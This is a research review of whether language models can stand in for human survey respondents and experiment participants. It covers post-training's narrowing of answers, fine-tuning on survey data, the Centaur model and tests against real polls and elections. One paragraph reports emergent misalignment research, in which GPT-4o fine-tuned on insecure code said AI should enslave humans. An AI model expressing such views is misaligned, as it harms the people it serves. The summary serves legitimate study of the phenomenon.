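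The accuracy figures look much less impressive next to two simple baselines. Always giving the most common answer to each question is right 52.6% of the time. Giving the most common answer in each country is right 63.2% of the time, although this figure uses the test answers themselves. Twelve of the 16 models in the study, including the base model and all three Tulu versions, scored below the lower baseline, although Ziaei writes that every model falls between the two. Both baselines have a spread ratio of zero within each country, so a model can become more accurate by giving everyone the same answer.

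Ziaei also tried four ways of training a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, on survey answers:

| Training | Exact matches | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 0.73 |
| Imitating each person's answer | 52.9% | 0.68 |
| Preferring the person's answer to someone else's | 53.0% | 0.62 |
| Reward for matching the person's answer | 38.6% | 0.70 |
| Reward for answers that are common in the person's country | 47.5% | 0.21 |

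The last reward was meant to teach the model the whole distribution, but it had the opposite effect. Suppose 60% of people in a country answer 1, 30% answer 2 and 10% answer 3. The reward is each answer's share divided by the largest share, so the three answers earn 1, 0.5 and 0.17. A model that answers in the same proportions as people earns 0.77 on average, but it would earn 1 by always giving the most common answer.

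The loss of spread was worst for Nigeria. After survey training, Tulu's spread ratio was 0.11 there, compared with 0.73 for the United States. Yet it matched 60.9% of the Nigerian answers and only 53.1% of the American ones, so a researcher who checked accuracy alone would have trusted the Nigerian simulation more. When asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, Tulu answered 1 ("never") on a 10-point scale for all 1,544 respondents. People's answers averaged 2.23 in Nigeria and 3.44 in Kenya. GPT-4o's answers to this question didn't vary either.

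Some of these results may be specific to these models and questions. The gap between Western and other countries was small or absent in the Qwen models, and there were only six questions. All the prompts were in English, although many of the respondents had answered in other languages.

### Taking only the most probable answer

Ziaei's main runs used a temperature of zero, so every model gave its most probable answer. This could make a model seem to have lost spread when it hasn't. Suppose 60% of Nigerians give one answer and 40% another, and a model assigns exactly those probabilities to every simulated Nigerian. At temperature zero, all the simulated Nigerians give the first answer, and the spread ratio is 0 even though the model's probabilities are correct.

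Ziaei therefore drew answers at temperatures up to 1 from two of the models with preference training on survey answers. For Tulu, only 3.7% of the answers changed at temperature 1, and the spread ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.51. Tulu's most likely answer must therefore have had an average probability of about 96%. For Qwen, 7.1% of the answers changed, and the ratio rose from 0.62 to 0.65. So the narrow spread of these two models' answers comes from the probabilities themselves.

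The test does not cover the study's most striking result, the fall in spread from 1.22 to 0.59. Ziaei didn't sample from the base model or from the three Tulu versions that came before survey training, so some of the missing spread may still be in those models' probabilities. Sampling would be unlikely to restore all of it, because in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, post-trained models nearly always gave the same option when they should have picked evenly. The base model also got a differently formatted prompt, and some of its extra spread was error. Its answers were on average 1.12 scale points from the real person's, compared with 0.93 after the first stage of training.

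Standard language-model training rewards a model for giving each answer the probability with which people choose it. A perfectly trained model, sampled at temperature 1, would therefore keep the full spread of people's answers, however short the descriptions of them were. Ziaei argues that training pushes the model towards the average answer for each description, because a short description can't determine a person's answer, but that would be true of a model trained to minimise squared error. Ziaei also estimates that predicting the average for each description would leave a spread ratio of 0.31. Tulu's ratios for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya were lower, which means its answers didn't reflect all the differences that the descriptions do predict.

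Two remedies recovered some of the spread. Replacing 5% of Tulu's answers with answers from the untrained Qwen model raised the overall ratio from 0.51 to 0.62 and Nigeria's from 0.13 to 0.36, but a less accurate model can add variety while assigning answers to the wrong people. The other was to have GPT-4o state a probability for each option and then draw an answer from those probabilities. This raised its ratio from 0.61 to 1.34, which is too high, and lowered its exact matches by 12 percentage points. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because drawing from even perfect probabilities produces fewer exact matches than always choosing the most likely answer.

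### Agreement and disagreement among people

Whether post-training helps or harms a simulation seems to depend on how divided people are. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, combined 20 datasets of human answers, from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas and risky choices, and tested 45 models. In simplified form, their score is

S = 100 × (1 − D(people, model) / D(people, even split))

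where D is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. A model that matches people exactly scores 100, and one that does no better than an even split between the options scores 0.

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. On questions where nearly everyone agreed, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, reached zero at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, and became a loss beyond that. On a yes-or-no question, that threshold is a split of about 76 to 24, so post-training would lower the score when a pollster asks about a closely fought issue.

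They then used regressions to divide the average effect of post-training into two parts. Narrower answers subtracted 1.74 points, and everything else, probably including better understanding of instructions, added 6.46, for a net gain of 4.72. They did not vary the spread of the models' answers while holding the models' other abilities constant, so these estimates depend on the regressions' assumptions.

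There are two further reasons for caution. The first is that base models tend towards an even split, which helps them on questions that divide people evenly. The second is that Hu and colleagues collected answers from the two kinds of model differently. They read the base models' probabilities for each option's letter, but asked the post-trained models to estimate what percentage of a group would choose each option. When they read the letter probabilities of post-trained models instead, the scores were much worse and often below zero. Some of the apparent benefit of post-training may therefore come from the way the answers were collected.

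The results for three sizes of the open model OLMo 2 show the separate stages:

| Size | Base model | After example replies | After preference judgements | Final assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| 13B | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 32B | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

As with Tulu, the first stage lowered the score at every size. In the largest model, preference training then more than made up the loss, which would have been hard to predict from Tulu's modest recovery in spread. The smaller assistants may just be bad at estimating percentages, so their low scores don't necessarily mean they know less about people than the base models do.

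Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8, and giving models more time to reason didn't help. Even the leading models often did worse than an even split on questions about manipulating others, conspiracy theories and what is funny. Hu and colleagues suspect that post-training makes it harder for a model to express views that an assistant should not hold. If so, that would be a serious problem for simulating people who hold them.

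### Base models as proxies

If post-training narrows a model's answers, a researcher might prefer to use the base model, the version from before post-training. The strongest evidence for doing so comes from multi-round games. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on more than 10,000 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated games. The base models predicted people's choices better in nearly ten times as many comparisons as the post-trained models did.

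The result reversed for games played only once, for choices between lotteries, and even for the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to post-training, which they say pulls predictions towards what people ought to do according to theory. This works when people roughly follow the theory, but less well once they start to retaliate or return favours. It may also matter that, after the first round, the prompt contains a record of the players' moves, and models learn to continue records in pre-training. So a base model may be a better choice for simulating a long negotiation than for a single survey question with a short persona.

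Base models are harder to use, though. They don't reliably follow instructions, so the researcher has to write a document in which the answer naturally comes next. Hu and colleagues ended their prompts with "Answer" and an open bracket so that the model would continue with an option's letter. This makes the result depend on the model's bias toward certain letters and layouts. Ziaei's base model gave a usable number in all but 12 of 10,000 cases with this format, but a long interview or an open question would be more difficult.

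The best models are also mostly unavailable as base models, since leading companies generally sell only the assistant versions. All the base models in SimBench were open models, and the best of them scored 15.9, far below Claude's 40.8. Researchers often have to choose between a weaker model with more varied answers and a stronger model with narrower ones. The stronger model is usually better for forecasting how a group will answer. A base model is worth testing for generating individual respondents who differ from one another, as long as the researcher checks that the variety is more than noise.

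### Side effects of training for another purpose

Training can also change a model's answers to questions that have nothing to do with the training material. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose replies contained security flaws without mentioning them. On a selection of unrelated questions, the new model gave harmful answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, 20% of the time, while the original never did. They call this emergent misalignment. It did not occur when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a purpose such as teaching, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to matter more than the code itself. One later explanation is that a model already contains malicious characters from pre-training, and that training on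 flawed code makes them more active. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this with an experiment in which blocking the internal activity associated with such characters during training reduced harmful answers from 27.7% to zero. Emergent misalignment varies between models, however, and *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) cites a test in which Qwen3-32B didn't show it.

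The same kind of training also changes how models answer as other people. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o complete a moral questionnaire as 100 different characters. Before the extra training, 19% of its answers were at either end of the scale. That share rose to 73% after training on insecure code and to 48% after training on secure code. On a personality questionnaire, training on secure code didn't increase the share of extreme answers, but it made the model's repeated answers as the same character less consistent. A company that fine-tunes a model, even on harmless data such as its own software, should therefore test it again before using it to simulate customers.

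## Fine-tuning on human answers

Fine-tuning a model on recorded answers from surveys and experiments usually brings its answers closer to people's than rewording the prompt does. But the gain shrinks as the test becomes less similar to the training data, and a model can match people's answers overall while getting the effect of an experiment wrong.

### One person's answer or a group's distribution

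Each training example pairs a prompt with a target. In one method, the prompt describes a person and a question, and the target is the answer r that the person gave. Training then reduces the cross-entropy loss

L = −log p(r | person, question)

where p is the probability the model gives to that answer. In the other method, the prompt describes a group, and the target is the group's whole distribution of answers, P. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities match the group's:

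L = Σ P(a) log(P(a) / p(a))

Suppose 60% of a group says yes to a question and 40% says no, and the model says yes with probability 0.9. With natural logarithms, the cross-entropy is 0.11 for each person who said yes and 2.30 for each who said no, an average of 0.98. If the model lowers its probability to 0.6, the average falls to 0.67, the lowest value possible, and the divergence falls from 0.31 to 0. The two losses differ by 0.67 whatever probability the model gives. No model can remove this 0.67, because people with the same description disagree. With enough data, both methods should therefore lead the model to the same distribution.

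A model that perfectly learned only the most common answer to each question would give that answer every time, even if many people answered differently. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of training with training on the full distribution of answers, using Llama-2-7B. On survey questions that were not in the training data, the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and people's was 0.173 before training, 0.163 after training on the most common answers and 0.106 after training on full distributions. Training on 100 copies of each question, with one answer per copy and each answer appearing in proportion to how often people gave it, worked almost as well as training on full distributions (0.107).

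### New people, new questions and new studies

How hard a held-out test is depends on what the model was trained on. The easiest test is to predict how new people will answer questions that were in the training data. New questions are usually harder. A new study changes both the questions and the setting, and a new population may differ in ways that no training example covers.

Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, measured several of these steps. Their dataset, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 Americans in 210 experiments, along with each participant's demographics. They trained Llama 3 8B on individual answers and measured the Wasserstein distance on a scale from 0 to 1.

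| Held out | Distance before training | Distance after training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some conditions of an experiment | 0.219 | 0.077 | 65% |
| Some questions of an experiment | 0.224 | 0.125 | 44% |
| Whole experiments | 0.219 | 0.153 | 30% |

Adding a written explanation to each training answer raised the reduction to 71% for new conditions and 49% for new questions, but worsened the results on new experiments.

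The result for new conditions is better than the human benchmark of 0.090, the typical distance between the real sample and a random resample of it. But in this test the model had already trained on answers to the same question from people in other conditions. If the conditions had little effect, the model could do well by repeating the distribution of those answers. Kolluri and colleagues didn't compare the model with this strategy. Their score also evaluates each condition separately, while an experimenter usually wants to know the difference between conditions.

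On entirely new experiments, the best fine-tuned model was Qwen2.5-14B. Fine-tuning reduced its distance from the human answers by 26%, from 0.205 to 0.151. An even spread over the scale would have scored 0.203, so before fine-tuning the model was no better than a uniform guess. GPT-4o scored 0.174, or 0.161 when its prompt included five people's answers to a similar question, so the fine-tuned model's distance was 13% or 6% lower. This is still a good result for a much smaller model that researchers can run themselves.

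Training made the spread of Qwen's answers more realistic but lowered its accuracy at predicting individuals from 72.9% to 69.5%. Ziaei's tests found the same tradeoff with GPT-4o. In the yes-or-no example, a model that answered in the group's proportions would match 52% of people, compared with 60% if it always said yes. Kolluri and colleagues also trained Qwen to prefer each person's answer to one given by somebody with a different profile. This raised individual accuracy to 74.0%, but the distance between distributions was 0.181. A company building digital twins and a pollster estimating a total might therefore want to train the same model differently.

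### Surveys, groups and countries

Suh and colleagues built a dataset called SubPOP for predicting how groups answer survey questions. It has 3,362 questions and about 70,000 pairs, each matching a group with its distribution of answers. They trained four models on 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, for 22 groups such as Southerners, Republicans and people earning under $30,000. They then tested the models on about 500 other Pew questions and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs.

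| Wasserstein distance | Pew, before | Pew, after | General Social Survey, before | General Social Survey, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Even split | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.208 | 0.208 |
| Resampled people | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

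The paper's headline figure is a reduction of up to 46%. The averages in this table show reductions of 32–40% for Pew and 39–42% for the General Social Survey. These are still large gains, and they carried over to another survey. However, the trained models' answers remained about three times as far from people's answers as a new sample of people's answers would be.

The models also improved on groups that were missing from the training data. For Llama-2-7B, fine-tuning closed an average of 47% of the gap to the resampled-people benchmark for the 22 trained groups and 43% for the others. It closed only about 30% for Orthodox Christians. To check that the model was responding to the group in the prompt, the researchers compared its answers for one level of education with real answers from another. The match got worse as the two levels grew further apart, as it does between real groups. The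 model didn't show this pattern before fine-tuning. But each prompt named only one trait, so the test provides little evidence about combinations such as young, religious Democrats.

Fine-tuning can also undo much of the narrowing that post-training causes. Before fine-tuning, the chat version of Llama-2-7B scored 0.308 on the Pew questions, much worse than an even split, because it often gave nearly all the probability to one letter. Fine-tuning lowered this to 0.109, close to the base model's 0.106. On the General Social Survey, though, the chat version reached only 0.148, compared with 0.121 for the base model. The base model is therefore probably the better starting point when a researcher can choose.

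In tests across countries, the ranking of difficulty depended on the measure used. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, trained models on part of the World Values Survey and tested them on new questions, new populations or both. After training with their method, Qwen3-4B had Wasserstein distances of 0.058 on new questions, 0.067 on new populations and 0.071 on both. By the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the ranking was reversed, and new questions alone were hardest. The tests used different sets of questions, which may explain some of these differences.

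### Centaur

The best-known model of this kind, Centaur, predicts behaviour in psychology experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained it on Psych-101, a dataset they compiled from 160 experiments with 60,092 participants and 10.7 million choices. The experiments cover gambling, memory, learning and planning, among other subjects. They rewrote each participant's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw, each choice and any feedback.

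Centaur starts from the base version of Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers left Llama's own parameters unchanged and added a small trainable correction to each layer:

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

X is the layer's input, Y is its output and W is the fixed table of parameters. L₁ and L₂ are the trainable tables, and α sets how much they count. Both trainable tables are thin, with an inner width of 8. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it holds 64 million numbers, while L₁ and L₂ together hold only 128,000. In total, the additions came to 0.15% of Llama's size. The loss counted only the people's choices, so the model wasn't trained to write instructions. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

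For the main test, Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and predicted the choices of the rest. Their score is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44 (a typical probability of about 64% for the actual choice), the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular experiments scored 0.56 (about 57%), and Llama scored 0.58 (about 56%). Centaur beat the specialised models in every experiment but one.

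In this test, Centaur always saw the person's real earlier choices, so the researchers also let it play whole sessions with its own choices as the history. In a task with two slot machines, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and it explored the less familiar machine about as much as they did. In another task, the simulated players used a mixture of strategies that resembled the one among people, which an average score alone would not have shown. Some repeated choices that had been rewarded, others planned ahead and others did both.

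The next tests used experiments that were not in Psych-101:

| New experiment | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar planning task, with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning from a law school admission test | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

The magic-carpet task changes only the story. The slot-machine task changes the structure, but Psych-101 already included tasks with two machines and with more than three. The specialised model was a weak comparison because it used settings from a two-machine task and did little better than chance, which scores 1.10 with three options. Logical reasoning was a new subject. Centaur improved on Llama there but may not have predicted people well. If the questions had the usual five options for that test, giving each option a 20% probability would score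 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

Binz and colleagues report that Centaur also predicted people's choices in six more kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games. But in other researchers' tests, it did not match the students in the 11–20 game, and its answers changed too little when Schröder and colleagues reworded moral scenarios.

They also tried to predict the activity of each brain region in 94 people who had done the planning task in a scanner, using the numbers inside each model at the same point in the task. Centaur's numbers gave better predictions than Llama's in every layer they tested, although nobody had trained Centaur on brain data. In a second study, five people read 1,000 short sentences. With all layers combined, the correlation with brain activity was only 0.007 higher for Centaur than for Llama, and the difference was not significant in any single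 layer. The planning result suggests that training on choices made Centaur's internal numbers more informative about the brain, but such predictions can be accurate even if the model and the brain reach their choices in different ways.

### What Centaur's predictions depend on

Critics have asked whether Centaur uses the task instructions or just patterns in people's choices. A person who has pressed the same key ten times will often press it again, so a model could predict the next choice from the earlier ones alone. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J.

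Centaur still predicted people better than the specialised models on all four tasks, both when it had no instructions and when it was told to answer J. When given only the choices, it did so on two. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Ding compares this kind of overfitting to a student memorising answers. Centaur had never seen these participants' answers, so it can't have memorised them, but it may have learned habits shared by everyone in the same experiment.

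The result from the instruction to answer J is weaker evidence than it seems, because Centaur is meant to predict a person's choices, and the rest of the prompt showed that the person did not always press J. A good predictor should expect that person to keep ignoring the instruction. Removing the instructions also leaves the descriptions of each trial, from which a reader could often work out the task. The result from prompts containing only the choices is harder to dismiss, though it covers only two tasks. In all four tasks, Centaur predicted significantly better with the original prompt than with any altered one, so it did use some of the information that the altered prompts lacked.

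Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, carried out a much broader test. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 by a similar method and removed parts of the prompt for eight of them in 27 experiments. For each version, they calculated how much of the model's advantage over chance remained:

R = (log k − loss with the reduced prompt) / (log k − loss with the full prompt)

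Here k is the number of options. With two options, the loss at chance is 0.69, so if the model's loss rises from 0.45 to 0.49, R is 0.20 / 0.24, or 0.83.

| Prompt | R |
|---|---|
| Full | 1.00 |
| Without instructions | 0.84 |
| With what people saw and the feedback replaced by phrases such as "a shape" or "some points" | −0.12 |
| Choices only, with a minimal list of options | −0.26 |

The models did almost as well without instructions, as in Liu and Ding's test, but they did worse than chance without the content of the trials. Xie and Zhu had reported that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when given only the choices. Oh and Gobet found that this held for the two sequential tasks Xie and Zhu had examined, but not on average.

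This is good evidence against the claim that such models need only a person's past choices, but the figures may exaggerate how much the content matters. The models had never trained on prompts full of phrases like "some points", and a model can do badly on an unfamiliar prompt even when the prompt contains useful information. Training a model on choices alone from the start would be a fairer test of how much those choices can predict.

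Oh and Gobet also shuffled the earlier trials. This barely affected the predictions in a task where people picked the odd one out of three objects and each trial was independent, but it did affect them in a task where each offer depended on the person's last answer. The models responded to order where it carried information, although two tasks are too few to show that they do so generally.

Their results on new experiments are more troubling for anyone who wants a general stand-in for people. All fourteen trained models beat the best untrained one, Qwen3-14B, on new participants in familiar experiments, but only three beat it on 18 new experiments. A large untrained model can therefore be a better choice for a new kind of experiment, though this doesn't mean that training made the models worse, since many of them were much smaller than Qwen3-14B. Size mattered a great deal on new experiments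 but hardly at all on familiar ones, where a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match the researchers' copy of Centaur.

Others object to the idea that prediction could amount to a theory of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether matching people's behaviour is a sign that a model shares their mental mechanisms. *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) argues that, whatever the experiment, Centaur completes a story about somebody taking part in it. On this view, Centaur may become increasingly accurate at predicting behaviour, but it is not a general theory of cognition.

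Binz and colleagues already concede part of this. They call Centaur a model of human cognition but describe turning it into a unified theory as the next step. They also give an example of a use that requires only good predictions. In an experiment where people chose between two products using expert ratings, the researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simple rule did not. These choices led them to a better rule that fitted the data as well as Centaur and that a person can understand.

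Binz and many of the same colleagues have since built Psych-201, a dataset 3.5 times as large. It covers about 208,000 participants, according to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*. Their paper *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that post-training consistently made models worse at predicting human responses, across model families and sizes, which is another reason to start from a base model. Psych-201 also covers more kinds of experiment. That may help more than extra participants, since each doubling of the number of participants in Oh and Gobet's tests brought a smaller gain than the one before.

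### Small samples and the effect of an experiment

Many researchers who lack millions of answers can still run a pilot study. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*, tested whether about 30 people's answers could improve a simulation. They used an unpublished experiment in which 929 Americans, split into eight groups, played attackers choosing between two targets. Each group saw one of four messages from a defender about new security measures, and the defender valued the targets either similarly or very differently. Participants estimated the chance that each target, or both, had the new measures, and then attacked one target or neither.

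Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 gave only 19 different sets of estimates in 929 simulated sessions, while people gave 340. Models fine-tuned on a quarter of one group, of four groups or of all eight gave between 244 and 374. Fine-tuning also at least halved the distance from people's distributions. The original model almost always attacked the target it considered most likely to be protected, which makes little sense for an attacker. The fine-tuned models chose that target much less often.

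None of the trained models reliably reproduced the original study's regression coefficients, which measure how the messages and the defender's valuations changed people's beliefs and decisions. The purpose of the experiment was to measure these effects, and a model can miss them even when its overall rate of attack is right. For example, if 40% of people attack after one message and 60% after another, a model that attacks half the time after either message matches the overall rate but shows no effect of the message. A model trained on a single group might fail because it has no data on the effects of the other messages, but training on all eight groups didn't solve the problem either.

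Wang and colleagues still recommend fine-tuned models for planning studies, because answers from models without fine-tuning vary too little. The number of participants a study needs is proportional to the variance of their answers, so if simulated answers have half the standard deviation of real ones, the planned study will have only a quarter of the participants it needs. Fine-tuning helps with this problem, but the required number also depends on the size of the effect, so a fine-tuned model that gets the effect wrong can still lead to a study of the wrong size.

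### Training data as a rival to the model

Fine-tuning a model to stand in for people requires answers from people, so a researcher who has already collected them could just report them. Huang and colleagues therefore used the training data as a baseline. They drew small samples from five large surveys in Europe, China and elsewhere, and tried to estimate how people with each combination of traits in the full survey had answered the same questions.

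| Wasserstein distance, average of five surveys | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small sample, with no model | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Model without training | 0.808 | 0.942 | 0.951 |
| Ordinary training on distributions | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.139 |
| Distribution Shift Alignment | 0.106 | 0.103 | 0.113 |

The objection largely holds for ordinary training, which did slightly better than the sample for two models and slightly worse for the third. Huang and colleagues' own method, Distribution Shift Alignment, adds a second stage in which the model learns how answers usually change when one trait changes, such as living in the countryside instead of a city. The model uses this to correct its estimates for small groups. If a sample has 200 young people from cities and only ten from the countryside, those ten answers are a poor guide to what young people in the countryside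 think. The model can instead start from the 200 and apply the city-to-countryside shift it learned from other age groups.

With this method, Huang and colleagues needed 53–69% less human data for the same accuracy, so about 310 to 470 people were enough where 1,000 would otherwise be needed. The method assumes that the shift is much the same whatever a person's other traits are. It will go wrong if living in the countryside goes with more conservative answers among the old but not among the young. Huang and colleagues measured the reduction against using the raw sample. Their baselines don't include ordinary regression models, which can also share information between groups, so a pollster with a good statistical model might see a smaller reduction.

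Human data can also improve a proxy without changing its parameters. Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, used 20 people's decisions about 20 products to find which of their earlier survey answers helped predict purchases. The search selected seven questions about restraint in spending and a taste for unusual brands, along with a rule for when each mattered. For 30 new people and 20 new products, GPT-5.4-nano predicted 62.3% of decisions correctly with this short profile, compared with 57.3% with each person's full survey history. When asked again, people gave the same answer 85% of the time. The gain is small, but a researcher can read the rule and see why the model made a prediction.

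The objection is weaker when old survey data can help predict answers to a new question. Public archives already hold the answers that Suh and colleagues and Kolluri and colleagues used, and one trained model can serve many later studies. The savings depend on whether old answers still describe current opinion, which SubPOP's tests don't show. Twelve of its fourteen Pew test surveys were older than all the training surveys, so the models were mostly predicting past opinion. A pollster who wants to know what people think after a new law or a war would need to test the model on surveys conducted after the ones used to train it.

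## Comparisons with new surveys and experiments on people

On September 30, 2026, the Pew Research Center, whose survey questions many of the earlier tests used, published its own comparison of digital twins with high-quality opinion polls. Its researchers created the twins by prompting language models with profile information. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and made especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Pew has a stake in the result because it believes that measuring public opinion requires speaking to the public, but other researchers have found similar problems.

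The twins also made some answers look nearly universal, as Smith notes. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, found a similar loss of minority views in GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1, using American survey questions on abortion and unauthorized immigration. Many researchers blame training text that represents some people's opinions better than others'. Li and colleagues think the pursuit of accuracy is a likelier cause, because a model that always gives the majority view matches the most people. But pre-training doesn't reward that strategy, so if they are right, the cause probably lies in post-training, which all the models they tested had been through.

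### Familiar questions and new ones

The most detailed error figures come from Verasight, an American company that sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in silicon samples failing. In its first study, in 2025, Verasight checked whether synthetic answers matched real ones overall, within groups, and for each imitated individual. According to the results quoted in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), even the best model overstated disapproval of Donald Trump and almost never answered "don't know", whereas about 3% of people did.

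Morris, Leff and Enns then tried to improve the method in *Synthetic Sampling Report II*. They used GPT-5, let it reason before answering, and added voter turnout records and information about each person's attitudes. They compared its answers with those of 1,500 adults. The changes did not reliably improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* tested the strongest version the researchers could build. The table shows each version's error in percentage points.

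| Version | Whole population | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| First study, several models | 4 to 23 on Trump's approval and voting intentions for Congress | About 8 on average, up to 15 for Black respondents |
| GPT-5 with extra information | 11.3 on an immigration question | – |
| Strongest version | About 2 on Trump's approval and voting intentions for Congress, up to 12.8 on newer questions | 10 to 14 for party groups |

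The strongest version did well on two questions that pollsters ask often. News reports regularly publish the answers, so a model may reproduce roughly what share of Americans approve of the president without being able to predict how they would answer anything else. A two-point error on Trump's approval therefore doesn't mean the error would be similar on a question about a new product. Adding more simulated people did not improve the results.

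Some of the errors within groups come from small samples of people. If only ten members of a group took part in a survey, the result for that group has a standard error of up to 16 points, so even a perfect simulation would often differ widely from it. This may explain part of the 30-point error that FlowingData quotes for one smaller group. It is a much weaker explanation for the errors for Republicans or Democrats, because any national survey includes hundreds of each. According to Futurism, the error for Black respondents came from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so it may not apply to larger or newer models.

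A company that writes its own test questions could also choose ones that models tend to answer badly. Morris and Leff avoided this in December 2025 by inviting other pollsters and market researchers to submit questions. *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* describes how they put these questions to 2,000 American adults and a matched synthetic sample. The questions covered politics, health care, education, society and daily life, and the synthetic sample failed to reproduce people's answers on both political and non-political subjects. The type of question mattered as well as the topic. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* reports that the model also ignored some answer options that people chose.

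### Forecasts made before an election

Sellers of digital twins report much better results. StatSocial's *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?* gives an average error of 3.3 points for the company's own twins, against 5 to 6 points for ordinary online panels. But StatSocial compared its twins with figures that Pew, Gallup and Nielsen had already published, so some of the right answers could have been in the model's training data.

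Academic tests on past elections have the same problem. Verasight's first report cites a study by Yu and colleagues in which a model reproduced the state results of the 2020 presidential election with a correlation above 0.9. The model may have memorized those results, but they are also easy to predict. Most states lean much the same way from one election to the next, so copying the 2016 results would also have given a correlation above 0.9.

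In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Morris, Leff and Enns fixed their forecasts five weeks before the vote, so the results could not influence them. They drew 1,000 personas for each of 14 states with competitive races and adjusted the mix to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. GPT-6-sol, a leading OpenAI model, then gave a probability for each persona's vote. They compared both the forecasts and the polling averages from the same day with preliminary results.

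They measured the error in the margin between the two parties by squaring the misses, averaging them and taking the square root. This total has two parts, the lean that all the forecasts share and the error that remains once the lean is removed:

total error² = shared lean² + remaining error²

| | Synthetic forecasts | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Total error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
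| Shared lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Remaining error, calculated from the rows above | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

An error of 8.3 points in the margin means an error of about 4 points in each candidate's share of the vote, because each point that shifts from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two. That is not far from the error on familiar questions in Verasight's earlier tests.

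Real polls did better on every row, but the evidence is weaker than the title's flat "No" suggests. About two thirds of the difference in squared error comes from the shared lean. All 14 races took place on the same day and in the same national mood, so they are little evidence of which method would lean further in another year. The polls also picked the winner in only one more race. The test does show that a good synthetic forecast had no advantage over polls, even on elections, which Morris and colleagues consider arguably the best case for the method. The forecast also relied on human data, since the election results and Pew's survey had fixed the mix of voters before GPT-6-sol answered anything.

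They also compared the synthetic voters with groups in a CNN poll. The model usually got the direction of the differences between groups right, with a correlation of 0.79, but made the differences too small. It erred most on young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. Knowing a person's party helps little with these groups, which are often the ones a campaign most wants to understand.

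### Differences between groups

Pew's twins exaggerated the differences between groups, while Verasight's synthetic voters understated them. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) found both errors in the same models. Ratto gave personas to three leading models and compared their answers with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, on seven topics including health, crime, employment and technology. Whether a model exaggerated or understated group differences depended on the topic, and the models rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. On specific questions, they erased differences in reported access to services and other lived experience, and exaggerated differences by education, sex and race.

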